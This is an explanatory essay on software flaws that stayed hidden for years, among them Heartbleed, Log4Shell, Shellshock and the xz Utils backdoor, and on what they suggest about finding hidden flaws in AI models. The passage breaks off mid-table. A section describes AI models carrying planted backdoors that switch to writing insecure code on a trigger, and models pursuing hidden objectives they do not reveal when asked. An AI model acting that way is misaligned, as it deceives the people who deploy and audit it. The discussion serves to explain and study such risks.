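# Long-undiscovered software vulnerabilities and backdoors, and what they imply for finding hidden flaws in AI systems

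## What a hidden software flaw is and how one comes to light

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone can use to make the program do what its owners forbid, such as give out passwords or run a stranger's commands. Programmers create most vulnerabilities by accident. Some have gone unnoticed for years in code that anyone could read and much of the world relied on. Two well-known examples are Heartbleed, made public in 2014, and Log4Shell, made public in 2021. These cases interest people who work on AI safety because an AI model may also contain flaws that nobody has noticed, and a model is much harder to read than a program.

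### Bugs, vulnerabilities and backdoors

A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave differently from what its designers intended. Bugs are common. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) cites an assumed ratio of about one bug for every 35 lines of code, which would mean almost 29,000 in a program of a million lines. Few of them matter for security. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme assigns identifying numbers to reported vulnerabilities. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited, according to *Vulnerabilities*, a page in the public database of NIST, the US standards institute. An attacker who exploits one can read private information, make unauthorised changes, or put a service out of action.

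Telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug takes judgement. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the AI-assisted reports that people now send to curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. Stenberg finds them technically correct but often wrong about whether a bug is a vulnerability.

The buffer overflow is a common kind of vulnerability. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an input but fails to check that the input fits. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses it carefully can take control of the program. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) describes a buffer overflow in a mail server from the University of Washington, caused by an overlong username at login. Usernames of ordinary length caused no trouble, so daily use did not reveal the flaw. Such a flaw is latent,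 meaning that it is present in a working system but has not shown itself or been noticed. The input or circumstance that sets it off, here the overlong username, is its trigger.

A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, or a hidden behaviour, that someone put there on purpose. In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon (2018) divide every backdoor into a source of input, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. For example, a home router's software might accept a secret password that its owner never set. The login page is the source of input and the password is the trigger. The payload is the code that skips the usual check, and the privileged state is the administrator's control the intruder gains.

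Thomas and Francillon define a backdoor by intention, since the builder knows about it and the user does not. NIST's glossary defines a *backdoor* only as an undocumented way of gaining access, which would also cover a test login that a manufacturer forgot to remove. In practice, intention is hard to infer from code. A programmer who wants a backdoor can write a buffer overflow and later call it a mistake, and Thomas and Francillon's framework accounts for this deniability.

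### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability passes through four phases: a programmer introduces it, someone finds it, the finder discloses it, and everyone who runs the program patches it. This shortens the life cycle that Arbaugh and colleagues set out. Later models build on theirs, including the one in *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of reported flaws.

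Usually no one notices when a flaw is introduced. A programmer writes a faulty line, the tests pass, and the line goes out with the next release. Arbaugh and colleagues measure a flaw's age only from that release, leaving out the time it spends in internal development and testing.

A flaw is discovered when somebody recognises it as a flaw. The finder may be a maintainer, an outside researcher or a criminal, and anyone who means to use the flaw has good reason to keep it secret. As a result, nobody can establish when the first discovery happened in many cases. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about; the name refers to the number of days they have known about it. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* uses the term a little more broadly, for any vulnerability without a publicly released fix.

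Detection latency is the time from a flaw's introduction to its discovery by someone who reports it. It includes any period in which someone else has found the flaw, kept quiet about it, and may be using it. Because the date of discovery is often unknown, researchers instead measure a vulnerability's lifetime, from the code change that introduced it to the change that fixed it. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) puts the average lifetime at around four years. Lifetime overstates detection latency because it includes the time taken to repair the flaw, but the error is usually small. According to figures from the code-hosting company GitHub, quoted in *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* (Schneier, 2020), the wait for a fix is just over a month after disclosure.

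In the third phase the finder tells others, often starting with the maintainers in private so that the fix and the announcement can appear together. Security researchers once disputed whether finders should disclose flaws at all. The answer depended on how often two parties independently find the same flaw, which is called rediscovery. If rediscovery is very rare, an announcement mostly helps attackers, who would not have found the flaw themselves, but if it is common, silence leaves users exposed to the next finder. Schryen cites Rescorla, who thought the chance of rediscovery extremely small and argued against disclosure, and Ozment, who studied rediscovery in the operating system OpenBSD and supported disclosure. Many people have recently begun running the same AI tools on the same code, and Stenberg lists duplicate reports among the results.

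A published fix protects only those who install it, so the fourth phase can last a long time. In February 1996 Jennifer Myers disclosed a flaw in phf, a small directory-lookup program that came with two web servers. Its filter against dangerous input omitted one character. Advisories explained the correction within weeks. Arbaugh and colleagues found that reported break-ins rose sharply only six months later, after someone had published an automated attack, and continued until November 1998. Users today have less time to install a fix, because AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working attack, as Anil Madhavapeddy argues in an article that InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises.

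### Open source and the people who check it

Open source software has public source code, the text that programmers write, and a licence that lets others modify and redistribute it. Its maintainers decide which changes go in and answer reports of flaws. Most programs today include many pieces of open source software that other people wrote, called dependencies. Schneier quotes GitHub figures showing that 94% of projects relied on open source components, with close to 700 dependencies on average. A flaw in one component can therefore affect a vast number of programs whose developers never looked at that component. Log4Shell was such a flaw, as was the backdoor discovered in 2024 in the compression tool xz Utils. The open source programming language PHP powers nearly 70% of websites, according to Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*.

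The number of people maintaining software does not necessarily grow with the number who depend on it. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) relays a warning from authors at the Association for Computing Machinery that many projects lack reliable funding while AI coding tools add to the work of review. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey.

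Developers look for flaws in four main ways. In code review, another programmer reads a change, usually before it goes into the program. In static analysis, a tool examines code without running it and flags patterns that often go with mistakes. In fuzzing, a tool automatically feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. In a security audit, specialists spend a limited period searching a whole program, or its riskiest parts, for vulnerabilities.

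Curl's developers use all four. They also run the program under tools that detect illegal memory access. Such a tool is an example of an oracle, a reliable way to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Without an oracle, a person has to work out whether each suspicion is justified. Stenberg says this takes hours to days per report, while the fix is usually quick.

### Enough eyeballs

The best-known argument that openness protects against flaws comes from the programmer Eric Raymond. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, he contrasted software that a small group builds in seclusion and releases rarely with Linux, an operating system that many volunteers built in public under Linus Torvalds, with new versions sometimes appearing more than once a day (Raymond, 1997). He concluded from Linux's success that "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and named this Linus's Law.

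Raymond also states the claim more carefully in the essay's chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, writing that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. He explains that each user strains the program in a different way and brings different tools to it, so every additional person raises the chance that someone will find a given bug easy. Debuggers also need little coordination with one another, so a project can easily add more of them. Torvalds corrected him by pointing out that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

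Raymond's main evidence was that Linux worked. He reasoned that if the law were false, such a complex system should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs, but it ran for months or years without stopping. This is fair evidence about bugs that disrupt people's work, since a user whose machine crashes has a reason to complain. It is much weaker evidence about vulnerabilities, because a latent one causes no trouble until an attacker triggers it, so a system with hundreds of them can still run well.

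Similar replies came early. Garfinkel (1999), in *Fiascos*, recalled the worm that spread across the internet in the late 1980s through fingerd, a program for looking up users. Fingerd used a function that does not check the length of its input, which programmers already knew was dangerous. Hundreds of institutions had the source code and dozens had modified it, yet no one warned about the flaw. In 2000 Elias Levy of the website SecurityFocus gave another example, excerpted in Linux Today's *Wide Open Source*. The company Trusted Information Systems had let customers see the source code of its firewall, expecting them to check it. Very few ever sent in a bug report, and Levy concluded that nobody seemed to be reading the code.

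In *The myth of open source security*, also published in 2000, in Datamation, John Viega described Mailman, a mailing-list manager he had helped write before he knew much about security. For three years it had a handful of glaring holes that anyone with a text-search command and a little knowledge could have found in seconds. Thousands of people installed it, and no one reported the holes. Viega found them himself once he had learned more. He thought every user had assumed that someone else had done the auditing.

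Viega also explained why people who do read code miss such flaws. Most are trying to change one part of a program, so they read only that part and think about the new feature. Reviewing for security requires understanding a great deal of code, and even experts find it tedious. Some flaws are harmless alone and dangerous only in combination with another flaw in a distant part of the program. Experts can also miss flaws in code they do review. The file server wu-ftpd had fewer than 8,000 lines of code, and auditors had examined it many times, yet subtle buffer overflows stayed in it for years. Researchers testing a detection tool on it got a warning about one of them, studied the code for a couple of days and decided that no one could exploit it. More than a year later, an expert audit showed that it could be exploited. Viega even asked who could rule out that an intruder had left one of these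 overflows as a backdoor.

These cases were selected, so they don't show how often public code goes unread. Nor do they show that closed code is safer, and Viega thought that access to the source did more good than harm. Schryen compared 17 widely used open and closed packages and found no significant difference in how vulnerabilities came to light or how vendors patched them. But his data include only published vulnerabilities, so they cannot show how many remained unfound in either group. The early replies do establish that an obvious flaw can survive for years in code that anyone may read, even if many people use it.

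### Flaws inside AI models

A program's behaviour follows from instructions that one person wrote and another can read. The behaviour of an AI model such as a chatbot comes from its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, set by training rather than written by a person. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights little by little until the model's outputs score well on an enormous number of examples. A developer can inspect every weight, but no line contains a rule such as "refuse this request", and reading the numbers does not reveal how the model will respond to a new input. Researchers can recover some of the structure in the weights, but they are a long way from fully translating the weights into something a reviewer could check.

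A model can have three kinds of hidden flaw. The first is a planted backdoor. Someone who can influence the training teaches the model to behave normally until a trigger appears, perhaps a particular phrase, and then to do something else, such as write insecure code.

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour but is not revealed by the model when asked. It can arise without anyone intending it, if behaviour that serves the wrong goal happens to score well in training. Ordinary software has no close counterpart. Finding such goals is the main purpose of an alignment audit, a systematic investigation of whether a model has goals or behaviours its developers did not intend.

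The remaining kind of flaw, failure on rare inputs, is most like the mail server flaw involving an overlong username. The model handles almost all inputs well but fails badly on an unusual one that neither its training nor its testing covered.

In software, even a flaw found late is normally patched. Some people who study AI risk worry about what they call the first critical try, the first time an AI system is in a position where nobody could correct its failure afterwards. A flaw still hidden at that point would do its damage before anyone could learn from it. Some software flaws have stayed hidden for years in code that anyone could read, which raises the question of what we should expect of AI models.

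## Heartbleed, Log4Shell and other accidental flaws that went unnoticed for years

Web servers, mail servers and many other programs encrypt data with OpenSSL, a free code library. It is mainly used for TLS, the protocol that protects traffic between a browser and an https website. In April 2014 OpenSSL's developers announced that strangers could read private memory from any server running a recent version with default settings. The flaw, soon known as Heartbleed, had been in the public source code for more than two years.

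### The length that nobody checked

A TLS heartbeat lets a computer check that the other end of a connection is still there. It sends a short message, and the other computer sends the same message back. According to *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, a request has one byte for the type of message, two bytes that give the length of the payload, the payload itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. The receiver copies the payload into its reply and adds its own padding.

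OpenSSL's code read the stated length and copied that many bytes without checking that the payload was that long. If a request carries the four-letter word "bird" and states a length of 4, the server copies four bytes and replies "bird". If the same request states a length of 20,000, the server copies 20,000 bytes, starting at the letter b. The word accounts for 4 of them and the padding for 16. The other 19,980 are whatever the program had stored next in its memory, and the server sends them all to whoever made the request.

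Two bytes can express numbers up to 65,535, so a single request could extract about 64 kilobytes, and an attacker could send unlimited requests. The extracted data might be worthless, or it might include passwords or the server's private key, the secret number a website uses to prove its identity. Communications of the ACM reported that one researcher needed 2.5 million requests to obtain a private key and another needed only 100,000. The fix was a short check that discards any request whose stated length exceeds its payload.

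The flaw was invisible in daily use. Legitimate software states the true length in its heartbeat requests, so ordinary heartbeats produced correct replies for two years. Attacks did not disrupt the server either, because Heartbleed only read memory, whereas a buffer overflow overwrites it and often crashes the program.

Most websites did not need heartbeats, because ordinary web connections already have session management. The feature was meant for a variant of TLS that runs over connections without it. OpenSSL's developers nevertheless turned heartbeats on by default, and administrators could remove the feature only by rebuilding the library.

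### The author and the reviewer

Robin Seggelmann, a German graduate student who had helped write the heartbeat specification, wrote the code as an unpaid volunteer. He said he had "missed validating a variable containing a length", in an interview quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2014). Stephen Henson, a member of OpenSSL's core team, reviewed the change and also missed the error. The code entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011 and reached users in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012.

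Seggelmann gave the interview partly to answer rumours that he had planted a backdoor. The code itself could not settle the question.

The Register (2014) suggested that Seggelmann and Henson were perhaps the only two people who ever studied the change to OpenSSL, a library of 429,699 lines of code. Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, wrote that the mistake should have been obvious in retrospect, and that none of the thousands of large companies using OpenSSL had reviewed the code after its release. But hindsight makes the reviewer's task look easier than it was. Someone who knows that a length check is missing can find the place in minutes, while Henson had to read a whole new feature and had no particular reason to suspect that line.

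Durumeric and colleagues thought a code review would likely have uncovered the flaw. The code had been reviewed, so they probably meant a more thorough review by someone looking for security problems, which is how Heartbleed was eventually found.

### Two discoveries in twelve days

On 21 March 2014, Google security engineer Neel Mehta found the flaw 811 days after the code was added. He had been reading OpenSSL's code for handling encrypted connections line by line, work he calls laborious in *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014). He says he started because serious flaws had turned up in other encryption software that February and March, and he was curious about the state of the rest.

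On 2 April engineers at Codenomicon, a security company, found the same flaw by testing. They had just added heartbeat support to a tool that checks how programs respond to unusual messages. Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug* reports that one reply was "unusually large". In another test, the server returned as much of its memory as they had asked for. The next day a colleague discovered that the company's own server was leaking its private keys. A fuzzing tool that watched only for crashes would probably have missed the flaw. The engineers found it because they sent a request that misstated its length and checked the size of the reply.

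Codenomicon reported the flaw to Finland's national cyber security centre, whose staff confirmed in a message on Openwall (2014) that Codenomicon and Google had found it independently. The flaw even received two CVE numbers, according to *The Heartbleed Bug*, Codenomicon's website about it. Google told OpenSSL's core team about the flaw on 1 April, and the Finnish centre told them on 7 April. Once the team knew that two groups had found it, they decided to release a fix and published it that day.

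It seems odd that nobody reported the flaw for 811 days and then two parties found it within twelve days. Mehta thought that encryption software was getting more scrutiny because it had become more important, particularly after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). If he was right, this growing interest may have led both parties to the flaw, even though neither had told the other about it. That would suggest the flaw went unreported for so long more because few people had looked than because it was hard to see. A single case cannot show how often separate parties find the same flaw, but researchers have measured this on larger sets of flaws.

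### Who was paid to look

Steve Marquess raised money for OpenSSL through a small foundation. According to his figures in Communications of the ACM, the project received about $2,000 a year in donations, and its total income, including commercial income, had never exceeded $1 million a year. It had one full-time developer, and he thought it needed at least six.

ACM Queue calculated that $2,000 in annual donations would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time per year, for more than half a million lines of code. OpenSSL had more money than that, most of it from contracts, but customers paid for features and support they wanted for themselves, and few contracts covered general maintenance or security review. The foundation also had about $100,000 of signed work waiting because none of the few qualified developers was free to do it. Marquess said in an article that Portside carried that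 OpenSSL had never had a security audit.

Marquess stressed the word "enough" in Raymond's principle about eyeballs, without rejecting the principle. He pointed out that visible code does not help if nobody has the time or motivation to look at it. Within three weeks of the disclosure, the Linux Foundation had set up a fund for critical open source projects, with plans to pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

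### Exposure and repair

Durumeric and colleagues began scanning the internet for vulnerable servers two days after the announcement. Many large sites had already installed the fix, so the researchers had to estimate how many had been exposed at the start. They worked out an upper and a lower limit for the encrypted sites among the million most popular:

- In their first scan, 60% of these sites supported heartbeats, and 91% of those ran server software that Heartbleed affected. Multiplying the two gives at most about 55%.
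- Heartbeats had arrived in the same OpenSSL release as two newer versions of TLS. In a survey from before the disclosure, 32.6% of sites supported at least one of those versions, and 72.7% of those ran affected server software. Multiplying these gives at least about 24%.

At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites had been vulnerable, as had at least 74 kinds of devices and software packages, including printers, security cameras, firewalls and a till system for pizza restaurants.

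The largest sites acted fast, and all but five of the top 100 were safe within a day. Two days after disclosure, 11% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable, and almost two months later 3% still were. If an attacker had already copied a site's private key, installing the fix was not enough, and the site also needed a new key and a new certificate, the document used to verify that the key belongs to the site. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those that did kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

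The researchers' own scanner had a latent flaw. Its default result was "not vulnerable", so whenever a test timed out, it recorded the server as safe. The team noticed that some servers had apparently gone from safe to vulnerable, which made little sense unless someone had removed a fix. They estimated that the scanner had wrongly recorded between 6.5% and 10.5% of servers as safe.

### Whether anyone had used Heartbleed earlier

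Days after the disclosure, Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed and used it. US intelligence officials denied this, and Schneier (2014), in *More on Heartbleed*, described their statement as free of word games. Mehta thought the report was unlikely to be true, but doubted that anyone would ever know.

Durumeric and colleagues searched recordings of old network traffic for attempts to use Heartbleed before it was announced. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had kept complete traffic for February and March of both 2012 and 2013, and from late January 2014 onwards. A second research centre had recordings from February 2014, and a decoy server in Amazon's cloud had them from November 2013. The researchers found no attempts before the announcement, and the first came about 21 and a half hours after it. They counted 5,948 attempts in total, from 692 machines, but about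 two thirds of the attempts came from a single public service for testing whether a site was vulnerable.

These recordings are good evidence that nobody was scanning the internet for vulnerable servers during the months they cover. They are much weaker evidence that nobody attacked a few carefully chosen targets, or used the flaw in the months between recordings. The dates of Heartbleed's introduction and repair are known exactly, but nobody can rule out that someone found it before Mehta and kept quiet.

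### Log4Shell and the feature that fetched code

Log4j is a free component that programs written in Java use to keep logs, which are running records of what a program does. The program's operators read them when something goes wrong. A website's log might record every failed login, along with the username the visitor typed. Volunteers maintain Log4j under the non-profit Apache Software Foundation, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages.

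Log4j could also replace placeholders in log messages with values such as the current date. In July 2013, a member of the open source community asked for a new kind of placeholder and supplied the code. The code used JNDI, a standard part of Java that looks up data and objects by name, including on other computers. Log4j's developers reviewed the change and accepted it on 18 July, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). This was the first case for the board, which the US government had set up to investigate major security incidents.

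The new placeholder let strangers run their own code. Suppose a visitor to a website types a placeholder in the username field, and the placeholder points to a computer that he controls. The login fails, and the website passes the text to Log4j to be logged. Log4j recognises the placeholder and uses JNDI to look up the address. The visitor's computer replies with the location of some Java code. Java then loads and runs that code with the same permissions as the website's own program.

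Each part of this chain worked as designed. Operators want a record of what visitors typed, developers found placeholders useful, and JNDI exists to fetch things from elsewhere. Together they were dangerous because Log4j filled in placeholders anywhere in a message, including in text supplied by strangers. The feature itself was the problem, whereas Heartbleed could be fixed by adding one missing check to a sound feature.

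### Eight years of public warnings

On 24 November 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to the Apache foundation, with a description, a pointer to the code and a working demonstration. This was about 3,050 days (more than eight years) after the developers accepted the change that introduced the flaw, and a little over seven years after the general release of Log4j 2 in 2014.

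Log4j was widely used in those years. In the three months before the flaw was reported, people downloaded it 28.6 million times, and almost 7,000 open source projects depended on it. The danger of JNDI was also public. At Black Hat, a large security conference, two researchers showed in 2016 how an attacker could use JNDI lookups to run code of their choice. The Cyber Safety Review Board lists related work from 2015, 2017 and 2019. Specialists had therefore known for five years that looking up untrusted text through JNDI was dangerous, and anyone could see in Log4j's source code that it did this, but nobody reported the connection.

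The board concluded that a focused review in 2013 could have caught the flaw, if the reviewer had enough experience with JNDI's effects on security. The volunteers who ran the project had no means of arranging such a review. Log4j's developers told the board that automated security testing would not have caught the flaw, though an extensive audit might have. This is plausible, because automated tools of the time mostly looked for crashes, illegal memory access and familiar coding mistakes, and Log4Shell involved none of these.

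The flaw stayed secret for about two weeks after the report. Log4j's developers work in public, so anyone could see the first proposed fixes on 29 and 30 November. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly obscured demonstration of the attack on the social network WeChat. The board thought someone might have worked out the attack from a trial version of the fix, but could not confirm this. Apache released the official fix on 10 December, earlier than planned. Within days the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second.

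Many people suddenly began studying Log4j, and by 28 December they had found four more vulnerabilities. Two of them, like Log4Shell, let an attacker run code under certain conditions, and a third let someone who could alter Log4j's settings do the same. The older code had not become any worse that month, so these discoveries are strong evidence that inattention, rather than a lack of flaws, explains much of the earlier scarcity of reports.

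The board found no sign of attacks before 9 December, apart from activity on 1 and 2 December that looked like tests of the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. It also found fewer attacks afterwards than many experts had predicted. The repair still took a lot of work. Log4j often sits inside a component of a component, and no list of its users exists, so organisations had to search their own systems for it. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the work. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

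Alibaba did not tell China's industry ministry about the flaw until 19 days after it told Apache, according to CBS News, which noted that Reuters had reported a penalty for the delay. The board could not confirm the penalty, but it worried that such measures would discourage researchers from telling maintainers about the flaws they find, which would keep other flaws hidden for longer.

### Three other long-hidden flaws

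Three more accidental flaws in widely used open source software stayed hidden for between 20 months and 25 years.

| Flaw | Age at disclosure | How it came to light | Why people missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shellshock, in the command program Bash | About 25 years (1989–2014) | Stephane Chazelas, an open source developer, reasoned about risky behaviour in programs | It came from a deliberate feature, written before web servers passed strangers' text to Bash |
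| Weak keys in Debian's version of OpenSSL | About 20 months (2006–2008) | Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, noticed that the random numbers were predictable | The keys looked and worked like any others |
| The sudo flaw of 2021 | Almost 10 years (2011–2021) | Researchers at the security company Qualys studied the program | Only an unusual combination of options and input set it off |

Shellshock was a flaw in Bash, a program that runs commands on Linux and similar systems. Other programs could pass Bash a function, a named set of commands, by storing it as text in the settings that Bash reads when it starts, but Bash also ran any commands that came after the function. This did little harm while the settings came from the machine's own users. Later, web servers began to put text from visitors into those settings, so anyone on the internet could use the flaw to run commands on the servers.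 Mehta thought Shellshock was more serious than Heartbleed.

The Debian flaw came from an attempt to improve the code. Debian is a version of Linux whose volunteers adapt other people's software, including OpenSSL. A tool for finding memory errors had flagged some lines in OpenSSL's random number generator, and a Debian maintainer removed them. Those lines had also supplied nearly all the randomness. Durumeric and colleagues explain that the change left only a few hundred thousand possible keys, few enough for an attacker to list them all. Each key still encrypted and decrypted correctly, so a user could find the weakness only by comparing many keys or checking where the random numbers came from.

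Sudo lets an ordinary user run chosen commands with an administrator's powers. One part of the program marked special characters in a command, and another part later removed the marks. A rare combination of options skipped the marking but not the removal, and the second part could then write past the end of its memory, which let any local user take full control of the machine. The two parts worked correctly together in normal use, so a reviewer who read only one of them would have had little reason for alarm.

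### Why the flaws stayed hidden

Ordinary use did not reveal the flaw in any of these five cases. This weakens Raymond's argument from the variety of users, because users vary only within the range of what honest people and legitimate software do, and no legitimate program labels a four-byte message as 20,000 bytes long. A million more websites running OpenSSL would have produced many more heartbeat messages but hardly raised the chance of anyone noticing the missing check.

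Log4Shell and Shellshock were also hard to recognise as flaws, even for someone reading the right code, because each came from a feature that developers had added on purpose. A reviewer checking whether the code worked as intended would conclude that it did. To see the danger, the reviewer would have to work out how an attacker could use the feature, which requires knowing about other software that may not have existed when the feature was written. There is no clear test for this kind of flaw, whereas a memory checker can detect a buffer overflow.

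Age and reputation also help hide a flaw. Code review concentrates on changes, so a line that nobody alters may be reviewed only once, when it is added. After it has worked well for years, people stop questioning it. This fits Bash and sudo but not Heartbleed, which arrived with a new feature in a library that was still changing. Mehta made the opposite point about Heartbleed, that every change is an opportunity for a mistake. He expected more old flaws in software that joins other programs together, and named the compression library zlib and the image library libjpeg.

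Lack of money is the most popular explanation, and it is partly right. The people who found Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the sudo flaw worked for Google, Codenomicon, Alibaba and Qualys, so paying specialists to look clearly helps. But Chazelas and Bello found theirs without being on a security company's research team. Large companies had also relied on OpenSSL and Log4j for years without reporting either flaw. They could have paid someone to look, but each could hope that another would do it, like the users of Viega's Mailman.

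### What famous cases leave out

People remember these flaws because they were severe and affected widely used software. Thousands of less serious flaws have received CVE numbers but little attention, so a list of famous cases cannot show how long a typical flaw lasts. Heartbleed is famous for going unnoticed, but it lasted less time than the average of around four years that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured.

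The explanations have a similar weakness. Many open source projects have few maintainers, little money and old code that nobody rereads, yet some of them may contain no serious flaw. To show that poor funding makes flaws last longer, a researcher would have to compare well-funded and poorly funded projects of similar size and purpose. These stories include no such comparison, so they show how a flaw can escape notice but not how much each cause contributes.

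The table's biggest gap is the flaws that nobody has found, because it measures each flaw's age up to its discovery. A list of long-lived flaws made before September 2014 would have left out Shellshock, which was by then about 25 years old.

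## The xz Utils backdoor and its discovery by chance

Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the other flaws described so far were accidents that nobody was trying to hide. In February 2024, someone planted a backdoor in xz Utils, a free set of tools for compressing files, and worked hard to conceal it. Most Linux systems include xz Utils because their developers use it to compress software packages and the core of the operating system. The backdoor would have let its owner run commands on many servers without logging in. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found it about five weeks later while measuring the speed of something else.

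### A tired maintainer and a helpful newcomer

Lasse Collin had maintained xz Utils since 2009, unpaid and largely alone. On 29 October 2021 a newcomer using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a small, harmless change. Several more followed. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which the programmer Russ Cox compiled from public messages, describes them as looking fine even in retrospect.

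In April 2022 another stranger, "Jigar Kumar", began complaining that Tan's changes were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. A third, "Dennis Ens", asked whether anyone still maintained the project's Java version. In June Kumar wrote that nothing would improve without a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. He added that xz was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work.

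Many of the email addresses behind this pressure appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases. Cox thinks they probably belonged to sock puppets, false identities invented to push Collin into sharing control. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) found no direct link between the accounts, so Cox's explanation remains an inference. The complaints would not have seemed odd at the time. Freund said in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024) that maintainers of free software constantly get guilt-inducing messages.

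By the end of June 2022, Collin was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer. By the end of that year, Tan could add changes to xz directly, and in March 2023 Tan built a release for the first time. Nobody has established who Tan was or whether several people shared the name.

Przymus and Durieux studied the project's 1,020 commits, or recorded changes, along with its messages and reviews. Most of Tan's contributions were documentation and translations, which build a reputation without attracting close scrutiny. Only eight commits were malicious, all from 2024. Tan's sudden expertise and the amount of time Tan spent on the project look suspicious now, but Przymus and Durieux concede that a keen and skilled volunteer would have left much the same record.

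Some of the preparation was public. In June 2023 "Hans Jansen", another account with almost no history, contributed a feature that lets the xz library choose between versions of a function when a program starts. The backdoor later depended on this feature. In July Tan asked Google to switch it off in OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open source projects, saying the two were incompatible. This was true, so the request looked like routine maintenance. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a bot labelled the request ready to accept because Tan was a listed contact for xz with a history of contributions.

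### Why reading the source would not have shown it

Open source developers keep their code in a repository, which records every change and who made it. Linux distributions, projects such as Debian and Fedora that assemble complete systems, often build their software instead from a release archive that the maintainer prepares and signs for each version. Maintainers of many older projects customarily generate some extra files for this archive on their own computers, so people expect it to differ a little from the repository.

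Tan divided the backdoor between the repository and the release archive. On 23 February 2024, Tan added two compressed files to the repository and presented them as test samples. A compression library needs damaged and unusual files for testing, and according to a note written long before Tan arrived, many of the samples were made by hand and so had no readable source. The next day Tan published version 5.6.0, with an altered build script that was in the archive but not the repository. When a distribution compiled xz, the script unpacked hidden code from Tan's files and added it to the finished library.

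Someone who read the whole repository would have seen two unreadable samples but not the code that activated them, which never entered the repository. Collin notes in his statement, *xz backdoor*, that the samples were harmless without that code. Someone who read the archive would have had to pick out one altered script among many legitimate ones. The script also worked only in a Debian-style or Fedora-style package build, so a developer who compiled the archive at home got a clean library. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, thought this restriction was probably meant to frustrate investigators.

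The real target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use xz, and its own source code had no flaw. But Debian, Fedora and several other distributions had modified OpenSSH to notify systemd, the program that manages a Linux system's services, once it had started. They did this by linking OpenSSH to a systemd library, which in turn loaded the xz library. The hidden code therefore ran inside OpenSSH, where it took over a function that checks digital signatures. Anyone with the attacker's private key could make the server run commands, while all other logins were checked as usual.

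An expert reviewing OpenSSH would have found nothing because the backdoor was in xz, whose reviewers had little reason to think about server logins. Richard Jones, who helped package xz for Fedora, wrote afterwards that his team would very probably have missed the backdoor even if they had spent days inspecting the archive (Jones, 2024).

### What Freund noticed

Freund, who works on the free database PostgreSQL, was testing a change with a tiny effect on speed, so he needed an otherwise idle computer. He saw short bursts of processor use by sshd, the part of OpenSSH that accepts logins. Automated scanners on the internet were guessing usernames, which is normal, but their attempts failed immediately and should have used almost no processor time. Freund ran a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time, which traced the activity to the xz library but could not match it to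 any named function.

He then remembered an odd warning from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. It had appeared a few weeks earlier in his automated database tests, after a software update. "Really required a lot of coincidences," he wrote that day in a comment on *A backdoor in xz* (2024), a discussion on the news site LWN.

Freund says the popular story, that he noticed his logins taking half a second too long, is a myth. He measured the delay only later, and found that a refused login took about 0.3 seconds with the clean library and 0.8 seconds with the backdoored one. The backdoor was slow because it searched the tables of function names in memory for the function it needed to replace.

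He could use the delay to check quickly whether the backdoor was active. The backdoor switched itself off when he started sshd normally from a command line or under some debugging tools. Sometimes it disappeared when he recompiled the library. During one build, he saw the same file produced more than once with different contents, about 50 kilobytes larger than before, and knew that something was badly wrong. He still blamed Debian's packaging until he found the altered script in the archive that Tan had published.

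To connect these clues, Freund had to know that a failed login takes little computation, that his profiler should have been able to identify the functions, and that Debian's sshd loads a compression library. He wasn't a security researcher, and he credits his experience across operating systems, libraries and databases.

He had also missed the backdoor once. When the Valgrind warning first appeared in late February, he looked into it, could not make sense of the build scripts, and suppressed the warning, hoping the next version would fix it. He doubts he would have found the backdoor in March if he had not remembered this.

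### How close it came to wide release

Freund alerted Debian and a private list for Linux distributors on 28 March, and published his findings the next day. By then several distributions had taken the new versions of xz into systems that they were preparing for release:

| System | Version of xz it had taken |
|---|---|
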